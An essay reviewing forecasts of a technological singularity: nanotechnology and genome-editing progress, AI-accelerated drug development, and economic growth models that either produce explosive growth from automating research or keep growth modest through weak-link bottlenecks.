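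In letters printed in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to each other without being held. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, already do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said he wanted factories that used conveyors and positioning devices, without enzymes or water. Smalley granted that a robot arm could push two molecules into reacting, but said the reaction would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

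Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was refuting a design Drexler had not proposed. The objection about the short list was much stronger than the one about fingers. Answering it required experiments, and in 2003 Drexler had only calculations.

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), an outside review requested by Congress, found that materials and fairly simple devices can assemble themselves from molecules. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so the chance of a perfect product falls with every added part. The committee judged that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of Drexler's proposed factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments.

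### What laboratories can build

DNA origami is the most productive method of building to a design at this scale. Paul Rothemund introduced it in 2006. He folded a viral DNA strand of about 7,000 letters into flat shapes some 100 nanometres wide, using more than 200 short strands as staples. Billions of copies form at once in a test tube, which no robot arm can match. But the copies are imperfect. *Quantifying absolute addressability in DNA origami with molecular resolution* (Strauss et al., 2018) found that a given staple was present and usable in 48 to 95 per cent of copies, depending on its position.

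Chemists have also built molecular machines that assemble other molecules, though very slowly. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made one that travels along a track and joins amino acids, the units of proteins, in a set order. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome adds around 20 a second.

The work closest to Drexler's idea comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual arrangement of an atomic-scale microscope. Upright molecules on a surface act as the tools, and the flat tip of the probe above them is the building site. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to place carbon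 atoms two at a time. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the site to expose reactive silicon, then lowered it towards a tool molecule until a carbon pair bonded to the silicon. When they pulled back, the pair's bond to the tool usually broke first, leaving the carbon on the site. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X.

The first carbon pair went to the intended place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. Three further steps in a longer sequence succeeded 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time, which gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four without an error. At 93 per cent a step, a structure of a hundred steps would be free of errors about once in a thousand attempts. Drexler's factory would need error rates many orders of magnitude lower, or very good ways to repair mistakes.

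The company has made a start on both. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues report that on bare silicon the original tool deposited carbon in only 54 per cent of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They redesigned the tool, chiefly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern of about ten atoms and to remove a stray atom left by an earlier error. These results count against Smalley's expectation that the wrong reaction would usually occur. They don't yet refute his "very short list", because the reactions are few and take place in a vacuum at −269 or −196 °C. Both papers are preprints from a company that wants to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues keep the underlying data private.

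Building is also slow. Cowie and colleagues take a new image after each tiny step of the approach and move to a fresh tool molecule after each transfer. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique about thirty years old that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface to make room for single phosphorus atoms. Engineers go faster by accepting less control. *Quantum computing advance* (Buntz, 2026) describes a Sydney company's grid of 15,000 dots in silicon, each containing roughly 50 phosphorus atoms. The company positions the dots very precisely, but the approximate count means it does not choose each atom. The company says it has patterned 250,000 such sites for quantum computers in eight hours.

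None of these devices can copy itself, as the argument for nearly free goods requires. Kurzweil's medical nanobots are about as distant as self-replicating devices. In 2024 researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm tested a DNA device that exposes a cell-killing pattern only in acidic surroundings such as a tumour, and it slowed tumour growth in mice by up to 70 per cent. The result is medically promising, but the device has no motor or computer and does not repair anything.

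### Reading and editing genomes

Genetics has come much closer to Kurzweil's expectations. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022, which is lower by a factor of about 180,000. Halving every two years, as with Moore's law, would have lowered the cost by a factor of only about 1,300. Most of the gap between the two opened between late 2007 and late 2011, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once and the cost dropped from about $7 million to under $10,000. Since late 2015, when a genome cost about $1,250, progress has been slower than Moore's law, even if one accepts the $80 genome that the company Ultima Genomics advertised in 2025.

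Cheap sequencing lets doctors find errors in a patient's genome, and gene editing can now correct or work around some of them. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, the first treatment based on the editing tool CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, send them to a factory for editing, and return them after the patient has had chemotherapy. Of 31 trial patients whom researchers had followed for long enough, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The American list price is $2.2 million. Vertex, which sells Casgevy, had counted only 39 patients treated outside trials by the end of September 2025.

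Doctors in Philadelphia went further in February 2025, when they gave a baby known as KJ a gene-editing treatment made specifically for him. It targeted a mutation that stopped his liver from clearing ammonia. *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (Musunuru et al., 2025) describes how the team developed the treatment in six months. KJ could then eat more protein and needed less medication. He is one patient, however, and the team could not ethically take a liver sample to check how many cells they had edited. If regulators let doctors reuse most of the safety testing for the next child, the method could spread quickly among rare diseases caused by a single faulty gene, though ageing has no single faulty gene to correct.

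### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which life expectancy rises by more than a year each year, so people's expected remaining years increase as they age. Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, popularised the idea in 2004, and Kurzweil expects to reach it in the early 2030s.

An adult's yearly risk of death doubles with about every eight years of age, so halving the risk at every age adds only about eight years of life. To add a year of life expectancy every year, medicine would have to keep cutting death rates by about 8 per cent annually. Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, found that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only 6.5 years since 1990, or less than three months per year. The gains were shrinking, partly because few people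 in those countries now die young, so further gains must come from keeping old people alive. Kurzweil's date requires progress to become more than four times as fast within about a decade. Demographers can't rule out a future treatment that would achieve this, but no treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people.

### One AI-designed drug

Rentosertib shows which parts of drug development AI has already made faster. Insilico Medicine, a drug company built around AI, used AI both to choose a protein to block and to design the molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The table compares its progress with typical industry times from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010).

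| Step | Rentosertib | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Target to chosen molecule | about 18 months, to February 2021 | 4.5 years |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 12 months, to February 2022 | 1 year |
| Phase 1 (safety in healthy people) | about 16 months, to mid-2023 | 1.5 years |
| Phase 2 (first tests in patients) | 2 years to published results of an early stage, June 2025 | 2.5 years |
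| Phase 3 (large trial) | not begun by June 2025 | 2.5 years |
| Regulatory review | | 1.5 years |

AI saved about three years at the start of the drug's development and almost no time afterwards. The phase 2 trial gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 in the 17 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the difference could be partly luck. The phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, a conventionally discovered drug for the same disease, needed 1,177 patients and measured their lung capacity after a year.

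About nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market, so AI would save more time if it picked drugs that failed less often. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, only about 40 per cent passed, which is close to the usual rate. The phase 2 figure is based on ten drugs, so it may change.

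### Whether AI can shorten the wait

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for a great acceleration in an October 2024 essay, which predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thinks a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR, account for most progress, and that many of them could have come years earlier if enough talented people had looked for them. In his view, millions of AI researchers could do that searching. Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time, but argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect an effect.

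He is right about small effects, and the Covid-19 vaccines are evidence for his view. Pfizer's main trial began in July 2020 and led to American authorisation that December. But its speed also depended on 43,000 volunteers and an epidemic that produced the 170 infections researchers needed within months. For a disease that strikes 2 per cent of untreated people a year, 170 cases would take about 8,500 person-years of observation. Researchers can finish sooner by recruiting more people, if they can find them, but they can't hurry a side effect that appears after five years. Cells need about a day to divide, and finding out whether a drug lengthens a mouse's life takes two or three years. A proposed trial of metformin, a diabetes drug that may slow ageing, would follow 3,000 older people for six years.

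AI could shorten some of these waits by finding early signs in the blood that predict later outcomes, though researchers must first follow patients for years to confirm that the signs are reliable. It could also help companies run many more trials at once, which would increase the number of new drugs each year. But each drug would take as long as before, and the increase would begin only when the first of the extra trials finished. If AI found the right molecule instantly and nothing else changed, the typical drug in the table would still take nine years to reach patients, nearly all of the decade in which Amodei expects a century of progress.

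## Growth models that produce a singularity

Standard growth models can produce a singularity. When economists add machines that can do the work of researchers, or of workers in general, growth often speeds up, and in some versions output becomes infinite on a definite date. The result depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much work machines can take over.

### The ideas production function

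Economists treat ideas differently from other inputs because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can share the first factory's design. Doubling the machines and workers should therefore be enough to double output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well should more than double it, a property economists call increasing returns to scale.

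The ideas production function is an equation that says how fast new technology arrives for a given research effort and a given stock of existing technology. A common form is:

dA/dt = c × R × A^(1 − b)

Here *A* is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. *b* measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances. If *b* is zero, a fixed team of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If *b* is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

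This equation does not produce a singularity as long as people do the research. Steady progress requires research effort to grow *b* times as fast as technology, and effort cannot grow faster than the population forever. In the long run, technology grows 1/*b* times as fast as the number of researchers.

If machines replace the researchers, population no longer sets the limit. Suppose that better technology lets the economy run proportionally more AI researchers, because chips get cheaper and programs need less computing. Then *R* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes:

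dA/dt = c × A^(1 + e), where e = 1 − b

A 1 per cent improvement in technology now provides 1 per cent more researchers and makes ideas *b* per cent harder to find. The exponent *e* is the difference between the two effects.

### How a date for infinity arises

The growth rate of technology, *g*, is dA/dt divided by *A*, so *g* = cA^e. If *e* is zero, the growth rate never changes, and technology follows an ordinary exponential that is finite at every date. If *e* is above zero, every improvement raises the growth rate. To find out where that leads, move all the terms in *A* to one side:

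A^(−1 − e) dA = c dt

Integrating from a starting level A₀ gives:

A₀^(−e) − A^(−e) = e × c × t

As *A* grows without limit, A^(−e) shrinks to zero. The left side therefore never exceeds A₀^(−e), although the right side keeps rising with time. The two sides can stay equal only until *t* = 1/(e × c × A₀^e), and at that moment technology is infinite. Since cA₀^e is the initial growth rate g₀, the date is:

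t* = 1/(e × g₀)

With initial growth of 2 per cent a year and *e* = 0.5, technology becomes infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. With initial growth of 10 per cent, it takes 20 years. The table compares the 2 per cent case with constant exponential growth.

| Year | Growth rate with e = 0.5 | Technology with e = 0.5 (start = 1) | Technology at a constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
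| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 80 | 10% | 25 | 5 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 7 |

Halfway to the singularity, growth has only doubled to 4 per cent, and it doesn't pass 30 per cent until year 93. Models of this type are therefore hard to test, because decades of unremarkable growth would not disprove them. A positive *e* also doesn't mean the singularity is near. With *e* = 0.05 and initial growth of 2 per cent, it is 1,000 years away.

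If *e* is below zero, technology still improves, but the growth rate falls towards zero. The sign of *e* therefore determines whether replacing researchers with machines leads to an explosion or a slowdown.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provided the best-known evidence on the sign. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could pay for. American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth had not increased. Productivity growth per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. In the chip industry, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in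 the early 1970s.

The estimate of *b* is the rate at which research became less productive divided by the rate at which technology advanced. For the whole American economy, *b* is about 3.1, which makes *e* about −2.1. If machines replaced every researcher and nothing else changed, growth that started at 2 per cent would fall to about 0.65 per cent after fifty years. There might be a large jump first if AI researchers greatly outnumbered the people they replaced, but no singularity would follow.

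For chips, *e* has the opposite sign. Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while transistor density rose by about 35 per cent, so *b* is only about 0.2 and *e* is about +0.8. However, transistor density is an engineering measure, and a chip with twice as many transistors isn't worth twice as much to most buyers. The contrast shows how an intelligence explosion could be mathematically possible within the computer industry while the same loop fails for the economy as a whole.

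Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test for AI software. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs used to improve them, software progress should become explosive once AI does the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software probably passes this test, but it measures research effort by the number of human researchers. This leaves out the computing power they use for experiments, which has also grown enormously.

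Past values of *b* may not apply to machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) distinguishes two reasons why research gets harder. One is the burden of knowledge: each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything new. An AI might escape this if it can absorb far more existing knowledge than people can. The other reason is that researchers find the easy ideas first, as anglers catch the easy fish. AI might be a better angler, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Bloom and his colleagues measured the combined effect, so their figure of 3.1 can't be used to work out how much of the difficulty would remain for AI.

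### Capital in place of workers

Growth can also explode when machines replace the people who make goods and services. Ordinarily, investment has diminishing returns. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives the example of handing a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. Output would rise, but after ten billion laptops, another billion would add almost nothing because nobody would be left to use them. If firms could also build AI systems that used the laptops as well as people do, each extra batch of laptops and AI systems could add as much output as the last.

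In the simplest version, output is *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of capital, including AI workers, and *A* is the output from each unit of capital. Suppose $3 million of capital produces $1 million a year, the economy invests a quarter of its output, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out annually. Capital and output then grow by about 3.3 per cent a year. If better technology doubled *A*, growth would settle at 11.7 per cent, and a second doubling would take it to about 28 per cent. But if technology improves by 2 per cent a year, each doubling takes 35 years.

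Davidson thinks AI would restore an old feedback loop. For most of history, better farming fed more people, some of whom had new ideas, and growth gradually accelerated. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. New ideas then raised incomes instead of population, and growth stopped accelerating. The theory implies that growth would accelerate again if new ideas led to more AI workers. Economists who attribute the Industrial Revolution to a single change in production methods have less reason to expect this.

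### Which cases reach infinity

Aghion and colleagues separate two outcomes that people often call a singularity. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a particular date. They think Vinge was predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil's 2045 marks the start of a Type I.

If machines make all the goods while research continues at a steady pace, the result is Type I, as in the example with $3 million of capital. If machines do all the research and people still make the goods, the result is Type II, provided *e* is above zero.

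A Type II explosion is possible even if people keep some of the work in both places. Let *m* be the share of goods production that machines do and *r* the share of research. When technology improves by 1 per cent, output and investment rise, and the capital stock eventually grows by 1/(1 − *m*) per cent. The extra capital increases research, and technology improves again by *r*/((1 − *m*) × *b*) per cent. Growth explodes if this return is larger than the original 1 per cent:

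r / ((1 − m) × b) > 1

With half of each kind of work automated and *b* at 0.5, the left side is 2, so there is a singularity. With *b* at 3.1, as Bloom and his colleagues found, the condition is much harder to meet. If machines took over all research and *m* stayed at about a third, which is capital's share of production today, the left side would be 0.48, less than half the value needed for a singularity. With research fully automated, machines would have to do more than 68 per cent of the work of producing goods and services to meet the condition.

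A note in Jones's annotated copy of the chapter says that the published proof of this case contains a wrong step and refers readers to a correct proof by the economist Philip Trammell. Another note links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The result still holds, but it assumes that tasks can replace one another fairly easily. If they can't, any essential task left to people becomes a weak link that holds back the rest.

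Under that stricter assumption, even endless automation may not cause explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year. Human researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which permanently raises the growth rate, but growth stays steady because some tasks always remain for people to do.

They also model an AI that improves itself without any help from the wider economy. Its intelligence becomes infinite if its own *e* is positive. Output also becomes infinite only if that intelligence can speed up physical work without limit, and there may be physical constraints that intelligence cannot remove. Commercial incentives are another obstacle, because if each invention replaced the last almost immediately, nobody could profit from an invention for long, and firms would stop paying for any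 part of research that still needed people.

### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use Bloom and his colleagues' estimate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and reach the same 68 per cent threshold. They think AI that could replace people everywhere would easily pass it, since doubling the number of machines and workers should roughly double output.

They then ask how fast an economy could grow without any new ideas, just by building AI workers. They assume that matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which would have cost about $15,000 per AI worker at the hardware prices of the time. Because that is cheap compared with what an average American worker produces, an economy that invested 20 per cent of its output, as Western countries often have, could grow by more than 30 per cent a year.

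The answer depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast. Kurzweil's estimate was twice as high. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so if that trend continued, a tenfold error would delay such growth by only about eight years. But the calculation leaves out robot bodies and assumes that buying chips for hundreds of millions of AI workers would not raise chip prices. It also ignores depreciation. If AI workers and other capital lost 30 per cent of their value annually, the economy would need to invest about 40 per cent of its output.

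Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including shortages of land and energy, a preference for human service, and regulation, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They expect governments to control AI about as imperfectly as they control nuclear weapons, because the economic and military rewards of AI are so large. They cite England's bans meant to keep its industrial machinery from foreigners. Smugglers took machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

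The English example shows that a country can't easily stop others from acquiring a technology, which is a narrower conclusion than Erdil and Besiroglu draw. Most rules that would slow AI's economic effect apply at home, such as a requirement that a doctor approve every treatment. Nuclear power, which they consider a poor comparison, shows that countries can restrict a valuable technology for decades. But it was never as valuable as a machine that could do any job, so it's unclear whether countries would restrict AI in the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even and warn against high confidence in that figure.

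### GATE and the substitution parameter

Most of these calculations assume nearly complete automation and don't describe the transition to it. Epoch AI built a model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) to simulate that transition. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in GATE's default run, world output grows by more than 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of economically useful tasks. For growth to exceed 30 per cent a year, AI must be able to do 50 to 70 per cent of those tasks.

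These figures depend on the substitution parameter, *ρ*, which measures how easily tasks can replace one another. At zero, they can do so fairly easily. The further *ρ* falls below zero, the more the unautomated tasks hold back the rest of the economy. Economists often express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*), which is below 1 whenever *ρ* is negative.

A formula from Erdil and Besiroglu illustrates how much the parameter *ρ* matters. If machines do some tasks for free and all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining share of tasks, *f*, output rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ). GATE's default value of *ρ* is −0.65.

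| Substitution parameter | Elasticity | Rise in output, 30% of tasks automated | Rise in output, 90% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 2.5 times | 345 times |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 100 times |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.7 times | 32 times |

At GATE's default setting, making work free in 30 per cent of tasks raises output at most 2.5 times, which is enough for five years of growth at 20 per cent. To keep growing that fast for longer, the economy must automate more tasks or add equipment. If displaced workers can't move to other tasks, the limit falls from 2.5 to 1.7. At 90 per cent automation, output can rise 32-fold even in the strictest row. This fits Potlogea and Ho's finding that much stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration in GATE. But a 32-fold rise spread over a century is only about 3.5 per cent growth a year, so the speed of automation matters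 as much as its extent.

Nobody has measured *ρ* for tasks that AI might do. Erdil and Besiroglu judge which values are plausible from estimates of how easily capital has replaced labour in the past, with elasticities of substitution ranging from 0.45 to 0.87. Those estimates come from economies in which machines always needed people for some tasks.

GATE's default forecast is for growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which the paper calls extremely unlikely. It adds three assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers can't change tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation.

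The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. The four largest technology investors plan to spend about 3 per cent of that sum in 2026. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference and take it as some evidence that the world invests too little. A more likely explanation is that investors have to allow for two things GATE leaves out, the time firms take to learn to use new technology and the robots that physical work requires. But GATE also leaves out growth in total factor productivity, and including it would make the forecast growth faster.

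### Research fields that help one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. Better chips run more AI researchers, who write better software, which helps to design the next chips. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns in each field.

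Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress can accelerate it together. For example, suppose that 1 per cent more research effort eventually improves software by 0.8 per cent, and that the same is true of chips. If AI does the research and only software improves, each 1 per cent of extra effort leads to only 0.8 per cent more, and progress slows down. If both improve, better software and better chips each add 0.8 per cent to the amount of AI research. The total increase is 1.6 per cent, which is more than the original 1 per cent, so progress accelerates.

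In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are the organisation's judgements, and the loops with better odds are slower because they involve building factories.

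In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other fields led to a singularity within six years. This result is the most serious challenge to the conclusion that Bloom and his colleagues' figures seem to support, because it doesn't require machines to take over most of the economy first. But the simulation is simple, and its result depends on how strongly software progress helps the other fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists as future work estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included.

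### From a model to a forecast

A growth model can prove that a singularity follows from certain assumptions, but the proof does not establish whether those assumptions are true or when they might become true. The finite-time formula measures the time to the singularity from the date when machines take over the research, and the model's equations do not determine that date.

The formula also can't be used to predict how long an economy could accelerate before it reached a physical limit. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek name land and energy as possible limits, and the formula includes neither. A few years of such growth could still make the world many times richer.

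Forecasters have to add judgements about technology to turn a model into a probability. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 10 per cent or more. He estimated a chance of over 30 per cent that human-level AI would arrive early enough and a chance of over a third that explosive growth would then follow, and multiplied the two. Progress in AI since 2021 is a good reason to raise the first estimate, but it has much less bearing on the second, which depends on how an economy would respond to machines that don't yet exist.

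Davidson also gave at least a 25 per cent chance that by 2100 the world economy would take about 50 years to double, growing about 1.4 per cent a year. He used the same theory for both forecasts. According to his full report for Open Philanthropy, the number of researchers has grown exponentially for the past 80 years, which was only enough to keep income per person rising at a constant rate. If populations stop growing and machines can't replace researchers, the ideas production function predicts that growth will slow.

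## Growth models in which bottlenecks keep growth modest

Most growth economists think of an economy as many tasks that depend on one another, so cheap machines for some tasks mainly make the others more important. The tasks still left to people are the weak links. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of development in 1993. Cold weather had made the shuttle's rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle, and excellent engines could not make up for a bad seal. Growth models with weak links apply the same reasoning to whole economies, and they usually predict that AI will make countries noticeably richer without causing explosive growth.

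### What happens when a fifth of tasks become free

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is the percentage by which a task's quantity rises, relative to the others, when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, this rise keeps the task's share of spending constant. Below 1, the quantity rises by less, so the share shrinks. At zero, firms use tasks in fixed proportions, as a carmaker needs one steering wheel per car however cheap steering wheels become.

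Suppose that tasks which now take a fifth of all spending become completely free. If *s* is their share of spending and *σ* is the elasticity, output rises, by Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so output is multiplied by 1/0.8², or 1.56. Spread over 15 years, that 56 per cent rise adds 3 percentage points a year to ordinary growth. Growth then returns to its old rate.

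The gain has two equal parts. The workers and equipment that used to do the free tasks move to the remaining ones, which then have a quarter more resources. That alone raises output by 25 per cent. The unlimited supply of the free tasks adds another 25 per cent. The first part doesn't depend on the elasticity, but it requires the displaced workers to find equally useful work elsewhere.

Most of the gain in output also comes long before the tasks are free. When they cost a tenth of what they used to, output is already up by 34 per cent. When they cost a hundredth, it is up by 49 per cent, and the tasks take only 2.4 per cent of spending. Making the AI another ten times cheaper would be a remarkable achievement, but it would add only a few per cent to output because so little was being spent on those tasks.

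### How much depends on the elasticity

The elasticity matters more as automation spreads. The table applies the formula to two cases and expresses each gain as extra annual growth over 15 years.

| Elasticity | Output if a fifth of spending becomes free (before = 1) | Extra growth a year | Output if half becomes free (before = 1) | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.5% | 2 | 4.7% |
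| 0.25 | 1.35 | 2.0% | 2.5 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 3.0% | 4 | 9.7% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 6.1% | 16 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9.3 | 16% | 1,024 | 59% |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

There is little evidence for any particular row. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and a value above 1 would mean there are no weak links. The main reason to expect a low value is that when farming became vastly more productive in the twentieth century, people spent a smaller share of their income on food.

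Technologists reply that elasticities estimated from the past may not apply to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that economists treat some numbers in their models as fixed when AI may change them. The objection is reasonable, since nobody has observed what firms do when the price of analysis falls to almost nothing. But the true elasticity could also be lower than 0.5, and Coey offers no estimate of a higher one.

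### Acemoglu's multiplication

The lowest prominent forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel Prize in 2024. He estimated that AI would raise American TFP by about 0.7 per cent in total over ten years. He relied on Hulten's theorem, under which a small fall in costs in part of the economy raises TFP by roughly that part's share of output times the cost saving, whatever the elasticity.

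Acemoglu starts with about a fifth of American work tasks, the share that AI could affect. According to Price of Thinking, he assumes that firms can profitably automate only about a quarter of those soon. His exact figure was 23 per cent, which he took from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy. Early experiments with AI assistants suggested an average saving of 27 per cent in labour costs, and labour makes up about 57 per cent of all costs, so the total saving on each task is about 15 per cent. The whole calculation is:

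0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007, or 0.7 per cent

Each of Acemoglu's numbers was defensible when he chose it, but together they fix AI's abilities at about the level of 2023. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains why he expected slow progress beyond that. He distinguishes easy tasks, such as computing a tax return, from hard ones, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough. Easy tasks have a clear measure of success, so an AI can learn to do them well. For hard tasks it can only imitate people, which would limit it to average human performance. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks that tasks vary continuously in difficulty and that AI will keep learning to do harder ones.

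Korinek's view fits the recent evidence better. AI systems have passed medical licensing exams, and METR's time horizon has grown from a few minutes to at least 16 hours since Acemoglu's experiments. But passing an exam doesn't show that a system can treat patients, and AI Frontiers notes that robots still struggle to fold laundry. Even if tasks lie on a continuous scale of difficulty, AI may still be far from handling the hardest ones.

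More optimistic assumptions would raise Acemoglu's estimate a great deal, but not to anything near explosive growth. If AI affected twice as many tasks, firms could profitably automate twice the share of them, and the saving on each was twice as large, the gain would be eight times higher. That would be 5.7 per cent over the decade, or a little over half a percentage point a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of his assumptions and estimated a gain of about 0.7 points a year, ten times his figure.

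Korinek's highest scenario has growth of 18 per cent a year, about 250 times the annual rate implied by Acemoglu's 0.71 per cent over ten years. AI Frontiers gives the difference as 25-fold, which treats the two numbers as covering the same period. Acemoglu's method relies on Hulten's theorem, which works only for small changes, so it could not have produced Korinek's number from any inputs.

### Weak links in the past and future

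In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure how important weak links have been. Jones also co-wrote the paper on ideas getting harder to find and the best-known models in which growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti assume that either people or machines can do each task, and that a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. The firm gains nothing at the moment of the switch, because the two cost the same then. It gains afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better and a person doing the same task mostly does not. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs.

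They then estimate what would have happened if American firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had improved just as they did. In that case, 87 per cent of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the growth came from automating new tasks, because improving machines that do the same tasks soon adds little when other tasks limit output.

Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks firms automated in which years for this result. No official statistics record that, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". The paper is also a preliminary draft whose numbers may change. The 87 per cent figure is therefore rough, but the mechanism does not depend on its exact value.

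In the model's projections, growth speeds up slowly because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In a second version, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Output then becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links.

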